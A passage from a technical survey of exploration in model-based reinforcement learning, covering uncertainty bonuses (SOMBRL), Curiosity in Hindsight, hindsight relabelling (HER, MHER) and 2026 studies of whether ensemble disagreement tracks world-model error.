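where r is the task reward, ‖s‖ is the size of the epistemic uncertainty over all state dimensions, and λ sets its weight. With λ = 0, the agent pursues only the task. As λ grows, it approaches the reward-free exploration of Plan2Explore.

The bonus can replace optimism because it bounds the error in the imagined reward. An imagined rollout departs from reality only where a prediction is wrong, and a calibrated model has a large s wherever its predictions may be badly wrong. Sukhija and colleagues prove that, if λ is large enough, a policy's real and imagined rewards differ by at most λ times the uncertainty along the imagined rollout. The imagined reward plus the bonus is therefore never lower than the real reward, which is what optimistic planning was meant to ensure.

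The same argument works without a task, because epistemic uncertainty can be treated as the reward. A policy's total uncertainty in the real environment is at most (1 + λ) times its total in the mean model. If λ is 2 and no policy has a total above 0.1 in the mean model, then none can exceed 0.3 in the real environment. Sukhija and colleagues use this bound to prove that, for common kernels, a planner that uses only the mean prediction shrinks the remaining uncertainty to zero. They conclude that reward-free exploration does not need the optimistic planner. λ appears only in the proof, so there is no weight to tune. The theorem still assumes a calibrated model, and it shows only that the mean planner eventually succeeds, not that it is as fast as OPAX.

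### Regret, and the size of the bonus

When there is a task, the usual measure is *regret*, the total reward lost by not following the best policy from the start. For SOMBRL, regret over N episodes is at most proportional to Γ^1.5 · √N, where Γ measures how much there is to learn about the dynamics and grows slowly with N for common kernels. If Γ stayed constant, the bound on average regret per episode after 10,000 episodes would be a tenth of the bound after 100. Similar bounds hold for discounted rewards and for an agent that learns in a single run without resets and updates its policy only after gathering enough new information.

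An earlier algorithm had a bound that was better by a factor of √Γ, but it had to search over all plausible dynamics. The bound of Curi and colleagues depends exponentially on episode length. For noise that is not exactly Gaussian, Sukhija and colleagues avoid this dependence by planning with a smoothed version of the average prediction.

The experiments use different values of λ from the proofs. In the proofs, λ is proportional to the episode length, β and the largest reward or uncertainty, and inversely proportional to the noise. For 200-step episodes, three state dimensions, β = 2, a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and a largest reward or uncertainty of 1, the formula gives about 11,000. SOMBRL used λ = 10 with Gaussian processes. On a real car, λ started at 0.5 and fell to 0 by the tenth episode, although in theory it should rise as data accumulate. Sukhija and colleagues treat λ as a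 setting to tune, so the theorem supports this form of bonus, but its guarantee does not cover the reported runs.

### From a pendulum to a real car

With Gaussian processes, SOMBRL earned more reward than H-UCRL on the pendulum and the car in the valley. It was also faster, taking 30 minutes to H-UCRL's 90 on the pendulum and about 14 to H-UCRL's 32 on the car. Sukhija and colleagues attribute H-UCRL's lower reward to the difficulty of its planning problem, which is larger because H-UCRL also searches over optimistic dynamics.

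They then added the bonus to three existing agents and compared each with its original version, which isolates the effect of the bonus:

- With joint readings, the bonus solved sparse-reward versions of the valley and pole-on-a-cart tasks that the original agents failed. The imagined data here were single steps from real states, so this version hardly looked ahead in its rollouts.
- With images, Dreamer with the bonus was about as good as plain Dreamer on most tasks. It scored on the Atari game Venture, where plain Dreamer earned nothing, and it solved two control tasks that plain Dreamer failed once large actions carried a cost. On two others, Reacher Hard and Finger Turn Hard, plain Dreamer needed fewer real steps, probably because λ was too large. The ensemble raised computing time by only about 10%, from 42 to 46 minutes per 100,000 steps.
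- On a remote-controlled car, the agent with the bonus learned to drift into a parking spot within 20 real episodes. The same agent without it succeeded in one attempt out of five and otherwise learned to stay where it was.

The car experiment is the most direct evidence here that pursuing predicted uncertainty can reduce the real experience an agent needs. But the researchers deliberately made the reward sparser than in the original car experiment, and with the original reward the two agents did equally well in simulation. The test also did not include an agent rewarded for novelty after the fact, so it measures the benefit of an uncertainty bonus but not of planning toward uncertainty.

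### When the environment changes

Calibration can fail even for a Gaussian process if the environment changes. For example, thousands of observations collected before a robot's motors wore down can make its model confident but wrong. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (Iten, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that the error bound then gains a second term, which grows with how much the dynamics have changed over the period the data cover. The model's own uncertainty does not include this term, so an agent that plans toward uncertainty has no incentive to collect new data where its old data are out of date.

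In a test on a pendulum whose maximum torque drops sharply partway through learning, SOMBRL trained on all its past data failed to adapt. Two versions that discard old data recovered. One empties its memory at regular intervals, and the other keeps only the most recent episodes. Discarding data takes more real steps, because a model with less data is more uncertain and the agent must explore familiar states again.

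## Curiosity in Hindsight and model-based relabelling

In reinforcement learning, "hindsight" refers to two different ideas. *Curiosity in Hindsight* proposes a novelty reward that excludes whatever the agent could not have foreseen. *Hindsight relabelling* lets an agent learn from a failed attempt by treating the place where it ended up as its goal. Neither plans toward predicted uncertainty by itself, because both start from past events. They still compete with planners in some respects, since Curiosity in Hindsight removes noise from a curiosity reward without an ensemble, and relabelling reduces the number of real steps needed when rewards are rare.

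### What the agent could not have foreseen

*Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2023) builds on BYOL-Explore, a 2022 agent that beat human players at Atari games where exploration is hard. BYOL-Explore summarises everything it has seen and done so far and uses this summary to predict a compact description of the coming images, up to eight steps ahead in Atari. The reward for a new image is the sum of the errors in all the earlier predictions of it. Training cannot reduce these errors below the level caused by randomness in the environment, so BYOL-Explore has the noisy-television problem.

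The remedy rests on a mathematical fact. Any random environment behaves exactly like a deterministic one with an extra hidden input:

x′ = f(x, a, z)

Here x is the state, a is the action, x′ is the outcome, and z contains all the randomness, such as the roll of a die. The agent can't know z before it acts, but after seeing x′ it can infer which values of z would explain that outcome. If it can then reconstruct x′ from x, a and z, it has nothing left to learn from that transition, however surprising the outcome was.

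The agent knows neither f nor z, so it trains three networks. A *generator* looks at the state, the action and the outcome and produces z, a list of 256 numbers. A *reconstructor* predicts the outcome from x, a and z. A *critic* estimates how much z reveals about the state and action. Two losses shape z:

- The reconstruction loss, ‖x′ − f(x, a, z)‖², is the squared error of the rebuilt outcome.
- The invariance loss, log [ p(z | x, a) / p(z) ], averages zero when z is independent of the state and action, and more than zero when it is not.

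Without the invariance loss, the generator could copy the outcome into z, making the reconstruction perfect almost at once and removing the reward before the agent had explored anything. The reconstruction loss trains the model to rebuild outcomes, so the reward fades in places the agent knows well. With both losses, z has to contain the unpredictable part of the outcome and as little else as possible.

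The critic estimates the invariance loss by comparing the z of one transition with 31 others from the same batch. If it can identify which z belongs to the given state and action, z contains too much information about them. The loss stayed close to zero during training, so nearly all of the agent's reward came from the reconstruction error.

Jarrett and colleagues prove that the combined reward, with a suitable weight on the reconstruction error, is at least as large as the divergence between the true dynamics and the learned model. If the networks can represent the environment exactly, the reward also falls to zero once training is complete. Ordinary prediction error has only the first property.

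### A bet on a die

Jarrett and colleagues explain the idea with a bet on a hidden die. The agent bets on 6 and learns only whether it has won. If it loses, the loss was unpredictable beforehand, but someone who knows the rules can deduce that the die showed a number from 1 to 5, which made the loss certain.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how three rewards behave. A win is 1 and a loss is 0. Before learning the rules, a single model predicts 0.5 for every bet, whatever the roll, while the five models in an ensemble predict 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7.

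| Reward | Before the agent knows the rules | After thousands of bets |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error (squared) | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Hindsight error (squared) | 0.25 | 0 |
| Ensemble disagreement (variance) | 0.025 | 0 |

After thousands of bets, the best possible prediction is 1/6, the chance of winning. It is off by 5/6 in one bet out of six and by 1/6 in the other five, so the average squared error is 0.14, and further betting does not lower it. The hindsight error does reach zero, because the roll and the bet together determine the result, and so does disagreement, because all five models predict 1/6.

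The invariance loss matters once the agent can place different bets. Suppose it bets on 6 half of the time and on "an even number" the other half. If z recorded only whether the agent had won, it would carry information about the bet, since the even bet wins three times as often. The average invariance loss would be 0.09 bit. A z that represents the roll would have zero invariance loss, because the roll has the same distribution under either bet. The generator receives only the bet and the result, so it has to pick at random among the rolls that fit them, which is why it also takes random noise as an input.

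The two rewards that fade would differ for a loaded die. If 6 comes up half the time, the roll still explains every result, so an agent that knows the rules earns no hindsight reward for discovering the odds. With an ensemble, the agent keeps earning reward until the models have enough data to agree on the odds.

### A maze with four kinds of noise

Jarrett and colleagues added the hindsight variable to BYOL-Explore, called the result BYOL-Hindsight, and left the rest of the agent alone. Their first test was a maze in which the agent sees only the 5 × 5 squares around it and has to get past four moving blocks. It received no reward from the environment. The score was how many of the four blocks it got past in an episode of 500 steps, over three seeds:

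| Noise | BYOL-Explore | RND | BYOL-Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Passes all four | Passes all four, later loses interest | Passes all four |
| Blocks wander at random | Rarely gets beyond the second | Explores the whole maze | Explores the whole maze |
| Random pixels cover a quarter of the images | Worse than with wandering blocks | Worse than with wandering blocks | Explores the whole maze, slightly later |
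| Random pixels appear whenever the agent stands still | Stands still to produce noise | Does badly | As good as without noise |

The bottom row is the hardest case for RND because the agent could produce noise itself and cover the maze with images that RND had never seen. When the noise came by chance, three quarters of the images were still clean.

The maze without noise checks that the extra networks do no harm. A method that suppressed rewards too eagerly would fail there.

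### Atari with unreliable controls

In Bank Heist, the player robs banks in a series of city mazes while avoiding the police. Banks reappear at random places and dynamite explodes at random times, so an agent rewarded for prediction error can collect rewards forever by dropping dynamite and going in and out of the mazes. BYOL-Explore did this and made almost no progress. BYOL-Hindsight scored far higher over three seeds, both in the ordinary game and with *sticky actions*, where the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the one the agent chose.

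In the ordinary game, BYOL-Hindsight ended with a higher score when it ignored the game's points than when it also pursued them. The agent that pursued points was far ahead early on, with almost 20,000 against 2,000 after 1.2 million training updates, but then improved more slowly. Jarrett and colleagues suggest that it stayed too long in each city to rob more banks, while the purely curious agent moved on to new cities. They expect the agent that pursued points to score higher eventually.

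Montezuma's Revenge is nearly deterministic, so adding sticky actions allows a comparison with and without noise. With sticky actions and no reward for points, BYOL-Explore stopped making progress immediately. BYOL-Hindsight found most of the rooms, again over three seeds, whether or not it was also rewarded for points. Without sticky actions, the two agents found about the same number of rooms.

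Sticky actions still hurt BYOL-Hindsight, reducing the number of rooms it found by about a quarter and its score per episode by about three quarters. Removing noise from the reward doesn't make the controls more reliable, and an agent that can't time its jumps dies more often. Jarrett and colleagues also tested BYOL-Hindsight on the ten Atari games with the hardest exploration, all with sticky actions. It improved on BYOL-Explore in most of them, but these runs had only one seed each.

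The experiments show that the method is robust to noise but provide little evidence about its sample efficiency. Each Atari run lasted 3 million training updates of 32 sequences of 128 steps, or about 12 billion steps of experience. The learning algorithm trains on fresh data, so most of these were probably real steps, several times as many as RND needed for its best-known result on Montezuma's Revenge.

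### The reward comes after the visit

BYOL-Hindsight is a reactive agent. Its generator needs the real outcome to produce z, so the agent can compute the reward only after reaching a state. The agent trains its policy with V-MPO, a *model-free* algorithm, which learns from real experience without simulating anything. The world model predicts several steps ahead, but only to score images that the agent then sees. Jarrett and colleagues say that keeping the model separate from the policy adds flexibility but could also be a limitation.

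*Curiosity in Hindsight* argues against using ensembles to deal with noise because training many large models takes a lot of compute and, in practice, the members often converge too early to the same outputs.

Plan2Explore and SOMBRL largely resolve the concern about computation, because their small ensembles add little to the computation that one large world model needs. The concern that the ensemble's models converge too early is harder to dismiss, because when they share a mistake, the agent has no reason to check it. Hindsight error avoids this problem in states the agent visits, because it compares the reconstruction with what actually happened.

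Ensembles, however, can score a state before the agent has visited it, which a planner needs. Jarrett and colleagues write that Plan2Explore does not fit into their framework, because it estimates expected information gain directly and has no prediction error for the hindsight variable to correct. Someone could still combine the approaches by training another network to predict the hindsight reward from a state and action, much as Sekar and colleagues did for ordinary curiosity. Jarrett and colleagues did not try this, and none of their experiments includes an ensemble. Their results therefore show that one model can handle noise well, but not that it does so better than an ensemble of five.

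### Learning how much error will remain

A simpler way to separate reducible from irreducible error is to estimate how large the error will be when learning is over, and subtract it. *Curiosity-Critic* does this with a second network, and the reasoning behind it starts from the whole history of the agent. Suppose that after every model update, the agent earned a reward for the total drop in error over all the transitions it had ever seen. Computing this would mean running the model over the entire history at every step. But the drops for any one transition add up in a simple way. If the error falls from 5 to 3 and then to 2, where it stays, the total drop is 2 + 1 = 3, which is the first error minus the last. So the agent can earn the same total by receiving, at each visit,

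reward = current error − error that will remain after training

For a screen of static, the two terms are about equal, so the reward is close to zero. For a predictable transition, the second term is zero and the reward is ordinary prediction error.

The remaining error isn't known in advance, so the second network, the critic, learns to estimate it from the state and action. Its training target is the world model's error just after each update. This should be easier than learning the dynamics, because the critic predicts a single number while the world model predicts a whole observation. If the critic underestimates the noise somewhere, the reward there stays high, so the agent returns and collects more data, which correct the estimate.

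The test world was a 30 × 30 grid. Each cell in the left half always shows the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, and each cell in the right half shows a new random pattern at every visit. On the random cells, the best prediction is 0.5 for every pixel, which leaves an error of √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07. The agent starts at the boundary, on the noisy side, and moves for 35,000 steps. The table gives the world model's final error on the predictable cells, averaged over five seeds, and where the agent spent its last 5,000 steps:

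| Reward | Final error | Time in the predictable half |
|---|---|---|
| Error minus the true noise level | 1.74 | 95.3% |
| Error minus the critic's estimate | 1.86 | 70.9% |
| RND on the agent's position | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| RND on the pixels | 6.84 | 1.3% |
| Prediction error | 7.11 | 0% |

The agent in the top row knows the true noise level, which a real agent would not. The critic came within 5% of that level on the random cells after only 400 steps, long before the world model had learned the patterns. With the critic, the error fell below 3 after 13,400 real steps, compared with 21,700 for RND on the agent's position. It took 25,300 steps when a table with a separate entry for each cell replaced the critic network, so most of the speed came from generalising across cells.

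This environment is small and easy. It has no obstacles, and random moves lead into the predictable half often enough to beat several curiosity rewards. The experiment left out ensembles to compare only rewards that need a single world model. The agent also didn't plan, but moved to whichever neighbouring cell had given the most reward in the past, with some random moves mixed in. The critic's estimate would be available for a cell the agent hadn't visited, but the current error would not, so this reward is also reactive.

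Such methods are still needed. In 2025, Hou and colleagues called robust exploration in the presence of noise an open problem.

### Relabelling failed attempts

Hindsight relabelling addresses rare rewards instead of noise. It applies to agents that receive a goal along with the state, such as a position where a robot arm should put a box. The reward is usually −1 at every step until the agent reaches the goal. An agent that never reaches it always gets the same reward, so it can't learn from the reward which actions are better.

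*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right but would have scored if the net had been further to the right. The method, HER, stores each episode as it happened, then stores it again with the original goal replaced by one that the agent did reach and the rewards recomputed to match. This is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses, but not how the environment responds to them. HER needs a learning algorithm that can use data from other policies, and a rule that maps any state to a goal it fulfils.

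In a toy problem, the state is a row of n bits, each action flips one of them, and the goal is a random target row. With 40 bits, there are about a trillion possible rows. DQN solved the problem for up to 13 bits without HER and up to 50 with it. Andrychowicz and colleagues argue that novelty bonuses would not help here, because the agent already sees many different states and there are too many to search.

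They then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck to a target out of reach, and pick up a box and hold it in the air, using five seeds. The learning algorithm alone failed at all three tasks. Adding a reactive bonus for rarely visited states led to some progress, but only on sliding. With HER, the algorithm solved all three almost perfectly. The best version replayed each step with four or eight goals that the agent reached later in the same episode.

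HER only teaches the agent about places it reaches, and does nothing to take it anywhere new. So in the lifting task, Andrychowicz and colleagues started half of the training episodes with the box already in the gripper. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) points out that HER relies on random exploration to reach the real goals, and that the chance of reaching them falls exponentially with their distance. HER typically fails at stacking several blocks, for example, so *Curiosity-Driven Multi-Criteria Hindsight Experience Replay* (2019) added a curiosity reward and a sequence of increasingly difficult tasks. Relabelling is still used to learn more from data the agent already has, for example in *GCHR* (2025).

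### Relabelling with imagined goals

A learned model can supply goals that the agent has never reached. Yang, Fang and colleagues (2021), in *MHER*, changed HER in this one respect. For a real transition from s to s′, the method works as follows:

1. It starts a rollout at s′ in the learned model and lets the current policy head for the original goal for five steps.
2. It picks one of the states along this rollout at random and makes it the new goal.
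3. It recomputes the reward of the real transition for that goal and trains on the result.

Suppose a robot on a track was trying to reach position 10 but turned back at position 4. HER can relabel its move from 2 to 3 only with positions it visited afterwards, so at most with 4. If the policy has since improved and now gets from 3 to 8 in five steps in the model, MHER can relabel the same move with 6 or 8 as the goal. As the policy improves, these imagined goals move closer to the real one, so the agent trains on gradually harder goals without anyone designing the sequence.

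MHER uses an imagined goal but takes the states and action from real experience, which limits the damage from model errors. It also trains the policy to imitate the recorded action whenever it receives the new goal.

Yang and colleagues tested MHER on five tasks in which a point or a robot arm has to reach a target. Training was short, at 3,000 real steps for each of the two point tasks, 15,000 for two of the arm tasks and 45,000 for the third. MHER learned much faster than HER and two refinements of HER that choose goals or past episodes more carefully. MHER without imitation also learned faster than HER, and it differs from HER only in where the goals come from, which is good evidence that imagined goals reduce the number of real steps needed.

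More varied goals alone do not explain MHER's gain. Goals drawn at random from the whole space did not work, and adding a little noise to HER's goals helped slightly in two tasks and hurt in a third. Yang and colleagues tried rollouts of up to seven steps, and five worked best. Even when combined with HER, two existing methods that make fuller use of simulated rollouts, by training on whole simulated transitions or adding up simulated rewards, did worse than MHER.

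All five tasks require the agent only to reach a position, not to move objects. Yang and colleagues found that the model could not fit the dynamics accurately in harder manipulation tasks, where HER most needs improvement.

MHER and PEG both simulate a goal-reaching policy to see where it would end up. PEG does this before a real attempt, to choose the goal that leads to the most uncertainty, while MHER does it afterwards, to choose new goals for relabelling an old attempt. To explore, MHER pursues the task's own goals, takes random actions 30% of the time and adds some noise to its other actions. It needs fewer real steps because it learns more from each one, and it could in principle learn from steps that a planner had chosen.

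## Two 2026 tests of ensemble disagreement

Plan2Explore, CEE-US and OPAX all plan toward states where their models disagree. They assume that the agent has something to learn in those states and little to learn where the models agree. *InDRiVE* (2025), which uses disagreement to pretrain a world model for self-driving cars, states that high disagreement "indicates unexplored or uncertain regions". Two papers from 2026 tested this assumption for world models that work from images by comparing disagreement with errors in the physical positions of objects.

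### Why ensemble members differ

The members of an ensemble usually share one architecture and one dataset. They reach different solutions because each network starts with different random weights and trains on the data in a different order. Some ensembles also use *bootstrapping*, which gives each network its own random sample of the data, drawn with replacement.

Bootstrapping can do harm because each bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the distinct training examples. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) reports that random initial weights and random data order were enough, and that bootstrapping made results worse. In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates (2025) measured how much of the epistemic uncertainty in classification tasks came from randomness in training and how much from the choice of data sample. Randomness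 in training contributed more, and an ensemble without bootstrapping captures only that part.

Neither source measures how far a state lies from the data. Training can leave two networks with similar predictions for an unfamiliar state, and their disagreement there is then low. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that stand in for engineering simulations, warns that ensemble members with highly correlated solutions give narrow uncertainty estimates even when their shared prediction is wrong.

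*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) describes an extreme case. If the agent has never received a reward, all the networks in an ensemble that predicts future reward may learn to predict zero everywhere, including in states the agent has never seen, and then it has no reason to go there. The paper's remedy adds a second network with fixed random weights, called a *randomised prior*, to each ensemble member and trains the sum of the two to fit the data. The trained networks compensate for the fixed ones in familiar states, so the members agree there, but the fixed networks push the predictions apart elsewhere.

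A short identity shows how much disagreement can reveal. For any set of predictions and any true value,

average squared error of the members = squared error of their average + variance of their predictions

Suppose five models predict that a pushed block will stop at 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2. The variance is 0.02. If the block stops at 10, the average squared error is also 0.02. If the floor is icy and the block slides to 30, the average squared error is 400.02, but the variance is still 0.02. The average squared error is never smaller than the variance, so high disagreement proves that the models are wrong on average, at least about the quantity they predict. Low disagreement doesn't show whether they are accurate.

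### Rollouts that drift back to familiar ground

A planner also needs disagreement to remain useful deep into an imagined rollout. *Local* uncertainty concerns a single predicted step, and *whole-rollout* uncertainty concerns how far the imagined trajectory has moved from the real one. A theorem in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) shows that the same local error can lead to very different rollout errors. It assumes that each model step multiplies the existing gap by at most L and adds an error of at most ε. With ε = 0.1, the bound on the gap after 50 steps is about 1 if L is 0.9, 5 if L is 1, and 116 if L is 1.1.

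Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues examined the recurrent world model used by Dreamer and Plan2Explore in *Biased Dreams* (Reinforcement Learning Conference, 2026). They trained it from images on four control tasks (swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a cheetah, a hopper and a walker move), with five seeds per task and a million environment steps per run. To each trained model they added five networks that predict the next latent state from the current one and an action, much like Plan2Explore's predictors.

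The experiment then went as follows:

1. Berger and colleagues picked the starting states with the lowest disagreement as familiar and those with the highest as unfamiliar, ten of each per run.
2. From each state, they let the model imagine 50 steps with the trained policy choosing the actions.
3. They ran the same actions in the simulator.
4. A decoder translated the imagined latent states into body positions, and they measured the distance from the simulator's positions.

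From familiar starts, disagreement stayed low and flat while the physical error grew. From unfamiliar starts, disagreement began high but quickly fell to the same low level, and the error again kept growing. When the model received a real image at every step, its predictions stayed accurate from familiar starts and improved from unfamiliar ones.

Berger and colleagues attribute this to *attractors*, regions of the latent space that the training data cover well and toward which imagined rollouts drift. Suppose the training data never show the cheetah on its back. A rollout from that position may contain a few odd steps and then a normal run, because most of the data show running. The predictors were trained on plenty of running, so they agree, even though the real cheetah is still on its back.

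Models that work on body-state readings, such as joint angles and velocities, tend to fail more visibly. When Berger and colleagues tested one for a similar cheetah from an unfamiliar start, its predictions became unstable, and its disagreement and error were both high. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also supports using disagreement with such models. It compared several uncertainty measures during rollouts of a hopping robot and found that plain ensemble variance followed the true error most closely. Much of the confidence in disagreement comes from experiments of this kind, and Berger and colleagues argue that researchers cannot simply assume it applies to latent models.

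The evidence that error grows while disagreement stays flat is stronger than the evidence that attractors are the cause. The attractor plots compress the latent space into two dimensions and show selected rollouts, and Berger and colleagues call the pattern an observation, not a definitive finding. Because they chose the unfamiliar states for their high disagreement, regression to the mean would also produce some of the later fall in disagreement, but it cannot explain why the error kept growing.

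The set-up differed from exploration in three ways. The models were trained on data from agents pursuing a task, which were narrower than an explorer's data would be. The policy in the rollouts sought task reward. A policy that seeks disagreement would try to steer away from familiar regions, though it can do so only if the model can predict states outside them. The rollouts were also more than three times as long as Plan2Explore's 15-step rollouts.

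### The slippery floor

*Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, December 2026) tested a different kind of world model, DINO-WM, which uses a pretrained image encoder with fixed weights. Only the predictor, which takes the features of the last three images and an action, learns the dynamics. In the task, Push-T, a round pusher moves a T-shaped block across a flat surface. Khan and Šiljak trained three predictors and used a small network, a *probe*, to read the block's position from the predicted features. They measured the error in pixels, in a scene 512 pixels wide.

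For predictions one step ahead, in situations like the training data, disagreement was a useful guide to physical error. The rank correlation between the two was 0.56, where 1 means they put all cases in the same order and 0 means their orders are unrelated. Part of this came from the block's movement, since fast-moving blocks are harder to predict, but the correlation was still 0.41 with movement held constant.

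Over imagined rollouts, the correlation fell to 0.22 by step 15 and to between 0.1 and 0.2 by step 50, which is close to chance. Disagreement and error both grow with time, so mixing early and late steps makes disagreement look like a better predictor of error than it is. In such a mixture, the step number alone ranked errors as well as disagreement did.

Khan and Šiljak then changed the physics partway through a run and compared each run with an identical one without the change. The models predicted one step ahead from real images, so they had a chance to notice. *Surprise* is the gap between the predicted features and those of the image that actually arrived. The numbers are multiples of the values in the unchanged run:

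| Change | Physical error | Surprise | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The floor becomes slippery | 2.79 | 2.08 | 0.77 |
| The pusher starts to grip the block | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Something shoves the block 80 pixels | 11.2 | 5.08 | 1.00 |

The shove could not have affected disagreement at first, because the models had not yet seen its result. Two steps later, with the displaced block in view, disagreement had fallen to 0.74. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in 2% of the runs on the slippery floor. The largest rise in disagreement, to 1.13, came from a change in the lighting, which does not affect the block.

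The block moved most on the slippery floor, almost twice as far per step as before. Disagreement normally rises with movement, so the extra movement alone should have raised it, but disagreement fell, including within every group of steps with similar movement.

### Removing the motion

The models may have missed the slippery floor because the image features do not show it, or because the predictors do not use what the features show. To find out which, Khan and Šiljak first trained a classifier on the same three-image windows. It scored 0.77 at telling slippery floors from normal ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so the features do contain information about slipperiness.

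They then replaced the two earlier images in one of two ways, keeping the current image and the action the same. In the *static* version, both were copies of the current image, which removes all motion. In the *swapped* version, they came from a different run, which keeps motion but shows the wrong scene. If a predictor uses motion to work out how the block is sliding, its predictions should be much worse with the static version.

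Removing motion from the earlier images made almost no difference. On the slippery floor, it lowered the released DINO-WM model's error by 2.5% and raised the three ensemble members' errors by 2% to 3%. Swapping in another scene raised the error by 6% to 65%. The predictors therefore use the earlier images but not the block's motion between them.

The training data explain why. On the normal floor, the block moves only while the pusher touches it, so the current image and action almost determine the next image, and a predictor gains little from learning to track speed. All the data also came from a single level of friction. On ice, the block keeps sliding after the pusher leaves, and all three predictors make the same mistake.

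Other image-based models also capture motion poorly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, trained three kinds of world model on simple control tasks, once from state readings and once from images. In most cases they could recover positions well from the latent states. Velocities were harder to recover, especially when the model had learned from images. Rollouts from the image-based models also became inaccurate sooner. On the cart-pole task, they gave the image-based models the true velocities. This raised the 10-step rollout accuracy score of TD-MPC2, a widely used agent that plans in latent space, from 30% to 81%. It did not help DreamerV3, so missing velocities explain only part of the problem.

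Khan and Šiljak argue that a more diverse ensemble would not help, because no statistic of the predictions can reflect something that all the predictions ignore. This holds for networks that differ only in their starting weights or data, but it is less clear for the randomised priors of Osband and colleagues. A fixed random network that receives all three images responds to motion whether or not motion is useful, and training would cancel that response only for the kinds of motion in the data. The data contain no block that slides by itself, so the ensemble members might disagree about one. Khan and Šiljak list randomised priors among the tests still to run.

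### How far the result goes

The ensemble in this study was small and only partly trained. Its three members received about 5% of the released model's training updates and 21% of its episodes, and their error on new data was more than twice as high. Incomplete training can add disagreement that has nothing to do with novelty. Khan and Šiljak point out that a uniform shift in disagreement cancels when they compare paired runs, and that the released model also ignores motion. But the released model is a single network, so it has no ensemble disagreement to measure, and the only evidence for the fall to 0.77 comes from the weak ensemble.

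The probe is also imprecise, with an error of 4.8 pixels in these tests against a median block error of 7.9. Correcting for this increased the effect of the slippery floor from 2.79 to 3.04, so imprecision probably didn't create the result. The study covers only one task and one world model, and a predictor trained on several levels of friction might well have learned to use motion.

*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026), an audit that Khan and Šiljak cite, tests disagreement more broadly. One part uses five predictors on the same kind of fixed image features, in a running-cheetah task. When a policy trained on the task chose the actions, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.678 with the error in predicted features. With random actions, the correlation was 0.027, indistinguishable from zero. A further test varied the starting situations and the actions separately,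 and disagreement became less informative as either moved away from the training data.

This is a problem for exploration, which deliberately moves away from the training data. Vakalis tried to fix it by combining disagreement with a measure of distance from the data. The combined score helped slightly on the model family it was built on, but it did slightly worse than disagreement alone when applied unchanged to two others, where disagreement had correlations of 0.776 and 0.417. Distance alone did much worse. Disagreement therefore remains the better default, but its quality varies widely between models, and a good correlation near the data does not guarantee a good one further away.

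The three studies do not agree about attractors. In the Khan and Šiljak experiments, disagreement kept rising throughout the 50 imagined steps. Vakalis saw imagined futures move toward the training data, but did not see the full pattern that the audit had specified in advance. Attractors may be specific to recurrent models like Dreamer's. All three studies found that disagreement predicts error well in some conditions but poorly in others, including long rollouts, unfamiliar actions and changed physics.

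### Why a wrong guess costs an explorer less

Khan and Šiljak are mainly concerned with safety. A robot that uses disagreement to decide when to stop trusting its model may act confidently on a slippery floor and break something. For that use, low disagreement where the model is wrong is dangerous, while a false alarm only wastes some time.

An explorer that follows a false alarm loses a few steps too, but it also sees what really happens. If odd lighting in one corner of a room makes its models disagree, it goes there, collects images and retrains, and the disagreement fades. Sekar and colleagues repeat this loop of planning, acting and learning throughout exploration. Neither test included the loop, since both measured models at a fixed moment without letting them learn from the states they had misjudged.

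An explorer also needs less from the signal than a safety system does. To choose a destination, the agent needs to estimate how much it would learn on arrival. The physical error at step 15 of a rollout includes drift from the previous 14 steps, and visiting the imagined state would teach the agent little about that drift. The fall from 0.56 to 0.22 therefore probably overstates the damage to exploration.

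Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, came closer to testing the whole loop. They trained a large image-based world model on 200 simulated tasks and computed three warning signals from the model itself. One resembles ensemble disagreement, but it measures variation across several runs of a single model with different random noise. After they divided each signal by the amount of motion in the scene, all three had absolute rank correlations of about 0.80 with the error of 24-frame rollouts. Motion was also a confounder for Khan and Šiljak, but dividing by it would not have fixed the slippery-floor result, where the block moved more and disagreement fell.

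Hansen and Wang then used one of these signals to explore ten tasks the model had never seen. The signal they chose decodes a predicted latent state into an image, encodes it again and measures how much has changed. The agent imagined candidate trajectories 32 steps long, carried out the one with the highest score and replanned every 16 steps. After 50 real episodes per task, they retrained the model and let it plan for the tasks themselves:

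| Data for retraining | Task score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.276 |
| Random actions | 0.228 |
| Exploration guided by the warning signal | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | 0.362 |
| Human play | 0.362 |

Guided exploration closed more than half of the gap between no new data and expert data, while random data made the model slightly worse. The scores come from three test episodes per task, so small differences mean little. The experiment is evidence that an imperfect signal can direct exploration well. It doesn't show whether predicting the signal saved any real steps, because Hansen and Wang did not include an agent that measured the same signal after acting.

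### Places an explorer would never look

The opposite mistake, a wrong prediction that all the models share, does not correct itself. As in the locked-door example, the agent has no reason to visit the place where it would discover the error, and optimistic planning does not help.

A patch of ice in a corner of the Push-T table would be such a place. The predictors would treat a block on the ice like any other block, so the explorer would not seek out the ice to push one there. If it got there by accident, disagreement would fall and the planner would steer away. Retraining might not fix this. As long as the predictors ignore motion, they cannot distinguish a sliding block from a resting one, and the difference is effectively random noise. With enough data, they would all converge on the same average prediction, so their disagreement would fade while they remained wrong about both sliding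 and resting blocks. The same would apply to other hidden properties, such as an object's weight or the wear on a gripper, if training did not lead the predictors to track them.

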